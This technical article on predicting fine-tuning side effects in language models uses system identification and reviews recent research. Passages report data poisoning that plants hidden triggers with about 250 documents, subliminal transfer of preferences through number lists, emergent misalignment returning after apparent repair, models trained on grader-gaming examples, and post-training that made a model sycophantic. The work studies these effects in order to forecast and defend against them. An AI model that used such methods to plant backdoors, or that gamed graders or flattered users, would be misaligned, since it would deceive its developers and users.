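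The right complexity also depends on how noisy the data are. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of question types, such as definitions and multi-hop questions, and predicted accuracy on a type left out of the mixture. With neuroscience papers as the source text, an additive predictor explained 77% of the variance on unseen mixtures for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Mistral-24B. Adding all 21 pairwise interactions raised these figures to 84% and 85%. On a medical corpus with about a tenth as many test items, the same interactions lowered the figure from 56% to 52%. The interactions may be just as real there, but the data were probably too noisy to estimate them.

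### A short run can hide a slow process

Suppose that the true response to a constant dose is

y(k) = 0.6(1 − 0.5ᵏ) + 0.9(1 − 0.95ᵏ).

The first term covers half of its remaining distance in each block, and the second covers 5%. The first five values of y are 0.345, 0.538, 0.653, 0.729 and 0.785. A least-squares fit of the one-state equation y(k+1) = a y(k) + b to these values, starting from y(0) = 0, gives a = 0.598 and b = 0.339. The fitted equation has a long-run value of b/(1 − a) = 0.84, but the true long-run value is 1.5.

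| Blocks | True y | True rate | One-state y | One-state rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.785 | 10.3% | 0.779 | 10.3% |
| 10 | 0.961 | 12.1% | 0.839 | 10.9% |
| 20 | 1.177 | 14.6% | 0.844 | 10.9% |
| 40 | 1.384 | 17.4% | 0.844 | 10.9% |
| Long run | 1.500 | 19.1% | 0.844 | 10.9% |

The residuals of the fit are 0.006, −0.008, −0.007, 0.000 and 0.009. They are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which suggests a missing slow state. The rises from block to block are also evidence of one. In a one-state system each rise is a constant fraction of the one before, but here the fraction increases from 0.56 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.73.

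Noise would hide both signs. With 400 answers per measurement, the standard error near a 10% rate is about 0.16 in log-odds, and it would take about half a million answers to make the last residual twice its standard error. AIC and BIC would also usually select one state, because the second state barely improves the fit to the first five blocks. A longer run is much more efficient, since about 600 answers at block 20 would usually be enough to show that the forecast of 10.9% is wrong, if the forecast itself had no sampling error.

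Choosing the right order doesn't remove the need for a longer run. The two-state equation

y(k+2) = 1.45 y(k+1) − 0.475 y(k) + 0.0375

reproduces the true curve exactly. Its long-run value is 0.0375/(1 − 1.45 + 0.475) = 0.0375/0.025 = 1.5. If the fit gave 1.44 or 1.46 in place of 1.45, the long-run value would be 1.07 or 2.5.

### Counting states with a Hankel matrix

Control engineers can also estimate the order before fitting any equation. They measure the impulse response, which here means the shift after one block of data and after each neutral block that follows it. For a linear system, these values equal the rise in the constant-dose curve at each block, so the two-state example gives 0.345, 0.193, 0.116, 0.076 and 0.055. The engineers then arrange the values in a Hankel matrix, like the one for inputs in the section on experiment design, with the first three values in the first row,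 the second to fourth in the second row, and the third to fifth in the third.

Without noise, the rank of a large enough Hankel matrix equals the order of the system. In a one-state system, every row is a fixed multiple of the row above, so the rank is 1. The two-state response is the sum of two such patterns, so the rank is 2.

Noise destroys this exact relation. Hokanson (2018) explains in *A Data-Driven McMillan Degree Lower Bound* that random errors almost surely make every row independent of the others, so the matrix has full rank whatever the order. Engineers therefore look at the singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern is present. In the noise-free example they are 0.498, 0.018 and 0. Noise can change each of them by at most the largest singular value of the noise matrix, which is roughly 0.02 if each measurement has a standard error of 0.01. That is enough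 to hide the second state. Even this precision would take about 200,000 answers per measurement at a 5% rate.

A longer response helps here too. With 39 blocks, the second singular value grows tenfold to 0.18, while the noise grows only about fourfold.

Zheng, Jedra and Proutière (2025), in *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification*, prove that a suitable cut-off recovers the order with high probability if the smallest true singular value is at least 1.5 times the cut-off. With less data, the method underestimates the order. It needed about 5,000 samples to recover the order of a simulated system with five states and little noise. *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification* (2019) also chooses the size of the matrix from the data. Few developers could collect 5,000 samples of behavioural data, so a more realistic aim is to find the smallest order that predicts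 held-out runs well.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Separate time scales also occur in real training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained models with 12.6 million parameters on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them for up to 10 million steps on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude longer. The models could also still interpret the rules when they appeared in a prompt.

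The time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η². Under the Adam optimiser, a steady gradient moves the weights about ηt in t steps, whereas random fluctuations move them only about η√t. The representations therefore seem to decay through accumulated noise. When the researchers changed the loss so that it no longer produced a gradient against rules the model had already suppressed, the representations decayed just as before.

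Halving the learning rate would double the fast time scale but quadruple the slow one, so a developer can't convert a two-state predictor to a new learning rate just by rescaling the number of steps.

The researchers found a similar pattern in an eight-layer model that they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much more slowly if French returned later. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the lag between the change in behaviour and the change in representations appeared only in some cases, so its importance for large models is uncertain.

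In the numerical example, a longer run reveals the slow state because both terms contribute to y. In the bilingual model, the rate of French output falls to nearly zero and stays there while the slow state continues to change, so measuring that rate for longer wouldn't help. The developer would need a different input, such as a short period of retraining on French.

Longer runs can still reveal late changes in ordinary outputs. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing emergent misalignment by constraining certain internal features during fine-tuning. The method worked over one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned as training continued.

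### Thresholds, delays and reversals

Linear systems obey superposition. Doubling an input doubles the response, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the separate responses. A threshold violates this, and the late fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment looks like one. But a linear system with a hidden state can also start slowly. Suppose that the data build up a hidden quantity z, and only z affects the behaviour:

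z(k+1) = 0.8 z(k) + 0.2 u(k)

y(k+1) = 0.8 y(k) + 0.3 z(k).

At full dose, the first four values of y are 0, 0.06, 0.156 and 0.271, and each rise is larger than the last. Comparing half dose with full dose would distinguish the two explanations. In the linear system, doubling the dose doubles every value and leaves the timing the same, whereas a threshold in the accumulated dose would make the change start earlier at full dose.

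Some apparent jumps come from the scale of measurement. If the log-odds start at −7 and rise by 1 per block, the rate goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12% and 27%, which looks like a sudden onset. This can't explain the DeepSeek result, which is an average score, not a rate.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition during emergent misalignment training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the direction its weights were moving in turned suddenly at about step 200. But this turn didn't recur in later phases of training, and such signals didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

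Rao and colleagues also alternated risky and safe advice. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, which then seemed immune to further risky advice. This would have been hysteresis, where the same input has a different effect depending on the system's history. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again, so the apparent immunity was largely an effect of answer length.

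One behaviour can also change late while the model as a whole changes gradually. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona. The share of harmful data had a smoother effect in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature rose with the share of incorrect answers, starting when only 5% were incorrect.

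More data can reverse an effect. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that accuracy on factual questions rose as the fine-tuning set grew from 60 to 240 examples, but often fell significantly with more. At constant dose, a linear predictor needs at least two states to produce a rise and then a fall. It can do so by adding a fast gain to a slow loss, if larger datasets mean more training steps.

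### When harmless data strengthen an effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports the clearest failure of superposition. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The ordinary lists alone had no such effect, so an additive predictor would have forecast 0%.

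The extra training steps don't explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists for just as long produced no German. Training on twenty times as many of the unusual lists, without ordinary ones, produced at most 4.0% German.

Misalignment also increased more when the training examples were mixed with ordinary answers. The examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training, 6.7% after training on these examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a dataset of the same size in which they made up only 20%.

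Clarke and colleagues suggest that the unusual lists don't show whether German goes with the name or with the number task, because the two always occur together. The developer in the running example had the same problem when u₁ equalled u₂ in every run. Ordinary lists include the task without the name, so they resolve the ambiguity. In a simple regression model of this, the strength of the learned link is

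L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of unusual and ordinary examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 unusual lists alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching ordinary lists gives 0.76. The formula is less accurate about the best mixture. For 30,000 lists it puts the peak at about half unusual data, but the experiment had its peak of 58.7% at a share of 30%.

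The effect of unusual training examples could depend on their count or on their share of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the count mattered. About 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The count also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment on related prompts rose as the share of harmful recipes in a dataset went from 10% to 30%, but raising the share normally raises the count too, so their result fits either explanation.

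In the German experiment, neither the number of unusual lists nor their share is enough to predict the effect. With 100,000 ordinary lists, it took about 500 unusual ones to produce the effect. The same share could have a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. The fine-tuning data that Souly and colleagues used always contained as many contrasting examples as harmful ones, and the rest was unrelated. Unrelated data have q = 0 in the regression formula and therefore no effect, so only the number of harmful examples would matter. This explanation of how the two results fit together is an inference, but it suggests giving a predictor separate inputs for unusual, contrasting and unrelated data, plus an interaction term.

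Other interactions are smaller. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) combined harmful data from four domains and found that the interaction made up about a tenth of the total shift in its internal measure of persona. But harmless data shifted that measure nearly as much, so the interaction accounts for most of the difference between harmful and harmless data.

### Dependence on order

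The order of fine-tuning tasks can have a large effect. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks, one after another. The score for classifying customers' intent was 25.9 when that task came first and 98.9 when it came last. A linear predictor with fading also gives the most recent data more weight, so this difference alone isn't evidence of nonlinearity.

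Gradients show where the rest of the order effect comes from. Take one step of gradient descent on dataset A and then one on B. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is B's Hessian. Doing the same for the reverse order and subtracting gives the result in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026):

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

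Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the order effect to a quarter. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that, for small steps, this formula correctly predicts which order gives the lower test loss 82% to 92% of the time.

With AdamW, halving the learning rate only halves the order effect, as Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. AdamW averages recent gradients, so the latest batches have not yet had their full effect when the run ends. In a window of 16 steps, the weight on a batch falls from 0.815 for the first batch to 0.100 for the last.

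Training order can affect comparisons between datasets. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders for each. Comparing one run from each mixture gave the opposite result from the average 16.5% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% at four times that rate. The differences in loss were small, but many side effects of fine-tuning are also small.

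### Three tests of linearity

A developer can test for these failures with a few extra runs. The table gives the linear prediction for each test, with numbers from the running example. All shifts are relative to a control run on neutral data. The last column gives the standard error of the discrepancy, where σ is the standard error of one log-odds measurement, including variation between seeds.

| Test | Linear prediction | In the running example | Standard error |
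|---|---|---|---|
| Double the dose | The shift doubles in every block | Five blocks of type 1: 0.504 at half dose, 1.008 at full dose | 2.4σ |
| Swap the order | Only fading makes a difference | One block of each type: 0.34 with type 1 first, 0.38 with type 1 last | 1.4σ |
| Add two interventions | The shifts add | One block with both types: 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 2σ |

The tests need precise measurements. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 5,000 answers in each of the four conditions, even without variation between seeds. Passing a test is also weak evidence about behaviour at larger doses or in longer runs.

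If a test fails, the developer should first try another scale. The next option is a bilinear equation, which Singh and Raman (2025) describe in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* as a form between linear and general nonlinear systems. With one state and one input, it is

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + c u(k) x(k).

The last term lets the data change how quickly an existing shift fades. Simfluence's equation has this form. An equation of this form can't reproduce the German result in the first block, because x is still 0 then. That would take a term that multiplies the amounts of the two data types together. For a threshold, the developer could fit a separate linear predictor on each side, but would need enough runs that cross the threshold to locate it.

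## Checking what the measurements can determine

A predictor with the right structure can fit every past run and still give wrong forecasts, because other parameter values may fit those runs equally well. Before relying on the predictor, the developer should check which parameters and forecasts the measurements determine.

### Parameters and predictions

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would leave only one possible value for it. It is practically identifiable if the available data narrow it to a usefully small range. The two-state curve in the previous section meets only the first condition, because a tiny error in one coefficient greatly changes the curve's long-run value.

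Some parameters fail even the first condition. Take a system with one hidden state x:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k)

y(k) = c x(k).

If x starts at 0 and the input is 1 in the first block and 0 afterwards, the outputs are cb, acb, a²cb and so on. Dividing any output by the one before it gives a, and the first output is the product cb. No experiment can separate b from c. In the running example, the pairs (b, c) = (0.3, 1), (0.6, 0.5) and (3, 0.1) all reproduce the response to type 1 data.

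This ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts of y, which depend only on a and cb. A prediction is identifiable if all the parameter values that fit the data give the same prediction, even when the parameters aren't unique. But when two data types always appear in equal amounts, only forecasts for equal mixtures of them are identifiable.

In *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that two linear systems without superfluous states respond identically to every input if and only if a change of coordinates in the hidden state turns one into the other. This change doesn't affect the fading rates or any forecasts. With one input, one output and ten hidden states, the unrestricted equations have 121 coefficients, but 21 are enough to describe everything the data can determine. Fitting only those 21 also makes the uncertainty easier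 to calculate, because the full set has infinitely many equally good solutions.

### What an experiment cannot reach

An experiment may also fail to reach part of the state. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, work out what the data then determine. For a system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) that starts at x₀, the state can only ever be a combination of

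x₀, B, Ax₀, AB, A²x₀, A²B, …

They call the set of these combinations the visible subspace. If the input varies enough, the measurements determine B and the effect of A inside the visible subspace, but nothing about A outside it. If the state has n dimensions and the experiment reaches v of them, n(n − v) of the numbers needed to specify A could have any value.

Suppose that the hidden quantity z from the section on experiment design also affects the behaviour:

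y(k+1) = 0.8 y(k) + 0.3 u₁(k) + 0.1 u₂(k) + θ z(k)

z(k+1) = φ z(k).

With z at 0 throughout the runs, n = 2 and v = 1, so two numbers, θ and φ, remain free. Suppose that θ = 0.2 and φ = 0.9, and the developer applies the fitted predictor to a different starting model in which z = 1. Three blocks of neutral data give y = 0.2, 0.34 and 0.434, which raises the rate of the behaviour from 5% to 7.5%. The predictor forecasts no change, and the developer could not have foreseen this error from the original runs.

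Ulusarslan's team confirmed this in simulations with ten state variables. Without noise, three of the four standard fitting methods they tried recovered the visible part almost exactly, while the error for the whole system stayed well above zero. Whether the full system could be identified depended heavily on the starting state. In another simulation, they set entries of the starting state to zero at random. A single rich experiment was enough to identify the full system in 27% of cases when each entry had a 25% chance of being kept, and in every case when all entries were kept.

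These limits are optimistic for fine-tuning. The theory assumes a linear system and exact measurements of every state variable, but a developer has only noisy measurements of the behaviour rate and cannot observe z directly.

### Equal behaviour, different response to training

In fine-tuning, b₁ depends on the starting model as well as the data. Two models might both show a behaviour in 5% of answers today, but one has b₁ = 0.3 and the other has b₁ = 0.6. After five blocks of type 1 data, the first would show it in 12.6% of answers and the second in 28.3%.

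Testing the two models on more prompts might not reveal the difference. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input u by two trained weights, c and w, so that its output is cwu. The settings c = w = 1 and c = 2, w = 0.5 give identical outputs for every input. But one small step of gradient descent changes the product cw by about

−ηg(c² + w²),

where g is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the product. The sum c² + w² is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the second changes more than twice as fast. The split between b and c in the hidden-state example had no effect on any forecast. The split between c and w decides how the network responds to training, and someone with only black-box access can't find it without training the network.

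The best evidence from real language models comes from *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026). They trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in three stages: towards a behaviour, then away from it until its rate was back near the original level, then towards it again. All the models therefore showed the behaviour at about the same rate when the third stage began, but those with a longer first stage changed faster in the third. The pattern held for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. In the misalignment experiment, training on benign data seemed to have repaired the models, but a few steps on the harmful data fully restored the misalignment.

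In these experiments, models with equal behaviour rates could still differ in their outputs. For Gemma-2-2B, Huang and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the safety examples from the first stage. The average log-probability per token was −1.38 in the base model. In models whose safety rate had returned to the baseline, it was −1.15 after a first stage of 128 steps and −1.04 after one of 1,024. A customer who can see token probabilities could therefore detect some of the training history that can't be seen in the behaviour rate. The signal was less clear for the misaligned data, where the log-probability stayed above the base model's but didn't rise steadily with the length of the first stage.

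A behaviour rate can hide such differences because it combines many distinct answers. Suppose two models each give a good answer 95% of the time. The first gives bad answer A 4% of the time and bad answer B 1% of the time, while the second gives A 1% of the time and B 4% of the time. If training directly changes the scores of the three answers, one small gradient step on answer B (η = 0.1) raises the log-odds of a bad answer by 0.11 in the first model and 0.17 in the second.

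### Reversion after harmless training

Harmless training might also revive a behaviour that earlier fine-tuning only suppressed. Samyak Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that capabilities a fine-tuned model had apparently lost could return within a few steps of further training. Jiaming Ji and colleagues later proposed a general explanation called elasticity. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the pretraining data vastly outnumber the alignment data and so pull the model back much more strongly, towards its pretrained state. In the running example, neutral data make the shift fade towards zero. If elasticity holds, zero would be the model's behaviour after pretraining rather than at release.

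The evidence for such reversion is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios, and the one trained with extra stories and articles about well-behaved AI did so in 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%. The team then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment generally stayed at its post-training level. An early draft had reported reversion after about 120 million tokens, but the team did not see it in this longer experiment.

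Huang and colleagues did find that harmless data can undo safety training. They taught models to answer safely and then trained them on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Safety declined, and at matched safety rates it declined faster in models that had learned from narrow, template-like examples. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' models had much broader post-training, with more than two million conversations. Their harmless data may also have been a weak test, because the models had already trained on the same multiple-choice questions. Both explanations are guesses, and a developer with a new harmless dataset would still have to test it.

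Tice's team also trained the models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All the models became broadly misaligned, and those with the lowest initial rates had no consistent advantage. A low rate before training is therefore weak evidence that b₁ is small.

### The same data on another base model

Subliminal learning is the clearest evidence that a dataset's effect depends on the model being fine-tuned. In the original experiment, published by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a teacher model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out everything but the numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on the filtered lists often came to prefer owls too. They found no such transfer when the teacher and student had different base models.

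A short calculation explains why the base model should matter. Suppose that the teacher is a slightly fine-tuned copy of the student, with weights that differ by Δ. Let J be the table of derivatives of the student's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is

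η |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. A student with a different base model has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Transfer can still happen without a guarantee. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on small Pythia and OLMo models, whose training histories are public. They tried many training settings and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

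| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
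| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model isn't necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. Exceptions can be large, with a rise of up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order. Tang and colleagues also found that the abilities to pass on and pick up a preference develop separately during pretraining, so two checkpoints from the same run can respond differently to the same data.

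Tests on larger models found no transfer between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student named dogs as its favourite animal 5.2% of the time after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, down from 10.1%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy that was good at it. In the paper's cross-model test, however, a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

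Ordinary text can carry a hidden preference from one model family to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over this transfer and cites follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in the text. Human readers and AI judges could often spot these traces. Effects that depend on meaning therefore probably carry over between models better than effects that depend on matching weights.

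The training recipe matters as much as the base model. When Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The choice of questions could also hide the effect. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers. An estimate of b₁ therefore applies only to one combination of dataset, starting model, recipe and test prompts.

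### Internal measurements as a substitute for training

A developer with access to the weights might hope to identify, without further training, which models will respond alike. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this on a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 97. The intervention changed weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Truong continued training from a checkpoint twice with the same batches, once with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and then restored, and once with it unchanged. The response was the difference between the two runs in the logarithm of the test loss, 500 steps after the checkpoint.

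Truong first checked that a checkpoint has a reproducible response at all, using 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs and repeating each comparison three times with different batches. After removing differences between runs, the variance between checkpoints was 0.1334 and the variance between repeats was 0.0094. The reproducibility was therefore

0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094) = 0.934,

with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.97. It fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, as the random choice of later batches had more time to affect the result.

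The next test used 15 internal measurements of the weights, the activations and the optimiser's behaviour. Within a run, they helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than that run's average, even after accounting for the size of the weights and the losses. For seeds left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual deviations was 0.33 to 0.46.

Truong matched each checkpoint with the one from an independent run that was expected to respond most similarly. Adding the 15 measurements to weight size and losses as matching criteria reduced the average gap between the matched responses by 16.1%. Truong then made 100 placebos by keeping the part of each measurement that weight size and losses could predict and shuffling the rest between runs. The median placebo reduced the gap by 12.9%, and 30% of the placebos did at least as well as the real measurements. The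 16.1% reduction is therefore not evidence that the measurements identify equivalent states across runs.

The test behind this negative result could have missed a weak signal. When Truong planted an artificial signal in the measurements, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real data. The tests of the internal measurements also reused data that had shaped their design. The study covers only one task, one tiny architecture and one type of intervention, and it doesn't involve language, fine-tuning data or unwanted behaviour.

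Truong suggests describing a training state by its responses to several small interventions instead, but didn't test the idea. Liu and colleagues did something similar with training pulses on language models, with mixed success on unfamiliar model families.

### Checks before forecasting

A developer can find many of these problems with four checks:

1. Profile the likelihood. Fix the forecast at some value, refit all the other parameters, and record how much worse the fit becomes. Then repeat this for a range of values. If the errors are normal with a known standard error σ, the 95% interval contains every value that raises the sum of squared residuals by less than 3.84σ² above its minimum. Take five blocks of type 1 data in the running example, where the true long-run rate is 19.1%, and suppose that the measurements happen to be exactly right. With 400 answers per measurement, the interval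 has no upper limit, because even a shift that grows in a straight line forever fits well enough. With 4,000 answers, it runs from about 14% to 55%. The best fits at those two ends put the rate after the sixth block at 12.3% and 15.4%, so the same data can support a short forecast but not a long one.

2. Perturb the starting model. Repeat a few runs from models that have the same behaviour rate but different histories, such as one trained towards the behaviour and back again. If they respond differently, the rate isn't an adequate description of the state, and the predictor needs a hidden state or a separate fit for each starting model.

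3. Repeat the key runs on another base model with the same recipe. If the effect changes sign or disappears, the fitted coefficients apply only to the first model. If it stays the same, that is encouraging but covers only two models.

4. List the data types that no run included. Past runs say nothing direct about their effects, however well the predictor fits. A ridge penalty leaves their coefficients at zero, which a developer could easily misread as a finding that the data are harmless. The forecast for these types should be "unknown" until at least one run has included them.

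## Forecasting side effects from the dataset before training

A predictor fitted to past runs can't forecast the effect of a type of data that none of those runs included. But the developer has the new dataset and the model, and can examine both before training. Some methods need the model's activations, while others need only a language model that can read the data. These methods forecast from the content of the data rather than from measured responses to it, so they aren't system identification in the strict sense. A developer could still use the methods' output as input to a fitted predictor, as TuneAhead does with its dataset features.

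### Projecting the data onto a trait

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarise the method in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The model answers once under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once under one that tells it to be kind, and the vector v is the difference in activations. To screen a dataset, the developer measures how much further its answers lie along v than the model's own answers to the same prompts:

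d = average of [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v / |v|.

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the training answer, yᵢ′ is the model's own answer, and a is the average activation over the answer. Without the subtraction, a dataset about crime might score high on "evil" just because of its subject.

The method can only warn about traits that the developer thought to measure. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, dishonesty and formality, and the model's own answers averaged (0.2, 0.5). A dataset whose answers average (0.8, 0.5) has d = 0.6 for dishonesty. A dataset whose answers average (0.2, 3.0) has d = 0 for dishonesty, although training on it would probably change the model's style a great deal.

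The developer also needs past runs to convert d into a behaviour rate. If datasets with d = 0.2 and d = 0.4 raised the log-odds of dishonesty by 0.5 and 1.0, a straight line through those points predicts an increase of 1.5 for d = 0.6, which would raise the rate of dishonesty from 5% to 19%. This conversion holds only for the model and training recipe used in those runs.

It also assumes that the same direction represents the trait whatever the training data. Li and colleagues tested a related assumption by extracting a "misalignment direction" from models misaligned by different datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misaligned answers from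 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. This is only indirect evidence about persona vectors, because these directions came from fine-tuned models rather than system prompts. Still, a screen built around one kind of harmful data could easily miss another kind.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did not choose a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They grouped the features into clusters and compared how active each cluster was in the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, an open preference dataset. If a cluster is more active in the preferred answers, DPO should make it more active in the model's answers too.

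They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured the actual changes. The forecasts explained 90% of the variance between clusters. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%, perhaps because many of these prompt types made up about 0.1% of the data. The analysis also found that some of Dolci's preferred answers comply with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after DPO. The trained model also became more sycophantic about speculative physics.

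The 90% describes differences between clusters within one training run, so it doesn't show that the method can identify the worse of two datasets. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so most of these changes are in-domain effects rather than side effects.

Counting how often a trait appears in the data would be a poor way to forecast how often the model will show it. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues made 5% of the training data mention goblins in both the supervised and DPO stages. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one test suite.

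### Adding the data's average to the untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the forecasting task Data2Behavior and propose a method that imitates training. They run the untrained model on every training example, record the activation hᵢ at the last token in each layer, and average:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.

They then ask the untrained model the test questions while adding this average, h, to its activations (a → a + αh, where α sets the strength), and measure how often the behaviour appears.

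The main test used four datasets that carry a hidden preference. The examples look unrelated to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor a GPT-4o screen found any sign of it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, with the shifts converted to log-odds.

| Favourite | Before | After training | Forecast | True shift | Forecast shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +1.02 | +0.81 |
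| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +0.79 | +0.96 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +6.38 | +1.00 |
| New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −4.49 | +0.44 |

The true shifts range from −4.49 to +6.38, while the forecast shifts all lie between 0.44 and 1.00. So the forecasts for pandas and the UK may look accurate mainly because the true shifts in those two cases happened to be close to 1.

The New York result is less of a failure than it seems, because fine-tuning on ordinary data without a hidden preference also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the biased data raised the rate to 3.4%, a shift of +1.47. The method may have correctly predicted the direction of the data's own effect but missed the effect of fine-tuning itself (the intercept c in the section on experiment design). A developer needs to know both effects to forecast the final rate.

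None of these was a blind forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues allowed strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result" for each dataset. The paper doesn't define "best", but it probably means the highest rate, because the New York result was given as 83.0% when a strength of 0 would have given 75.8%, which is closer to the truth. Choosing the highest rate could never forecast a fall. In practice, the developer would have to fix the strength, α, in advance, and the right value depends on both the model and the task.

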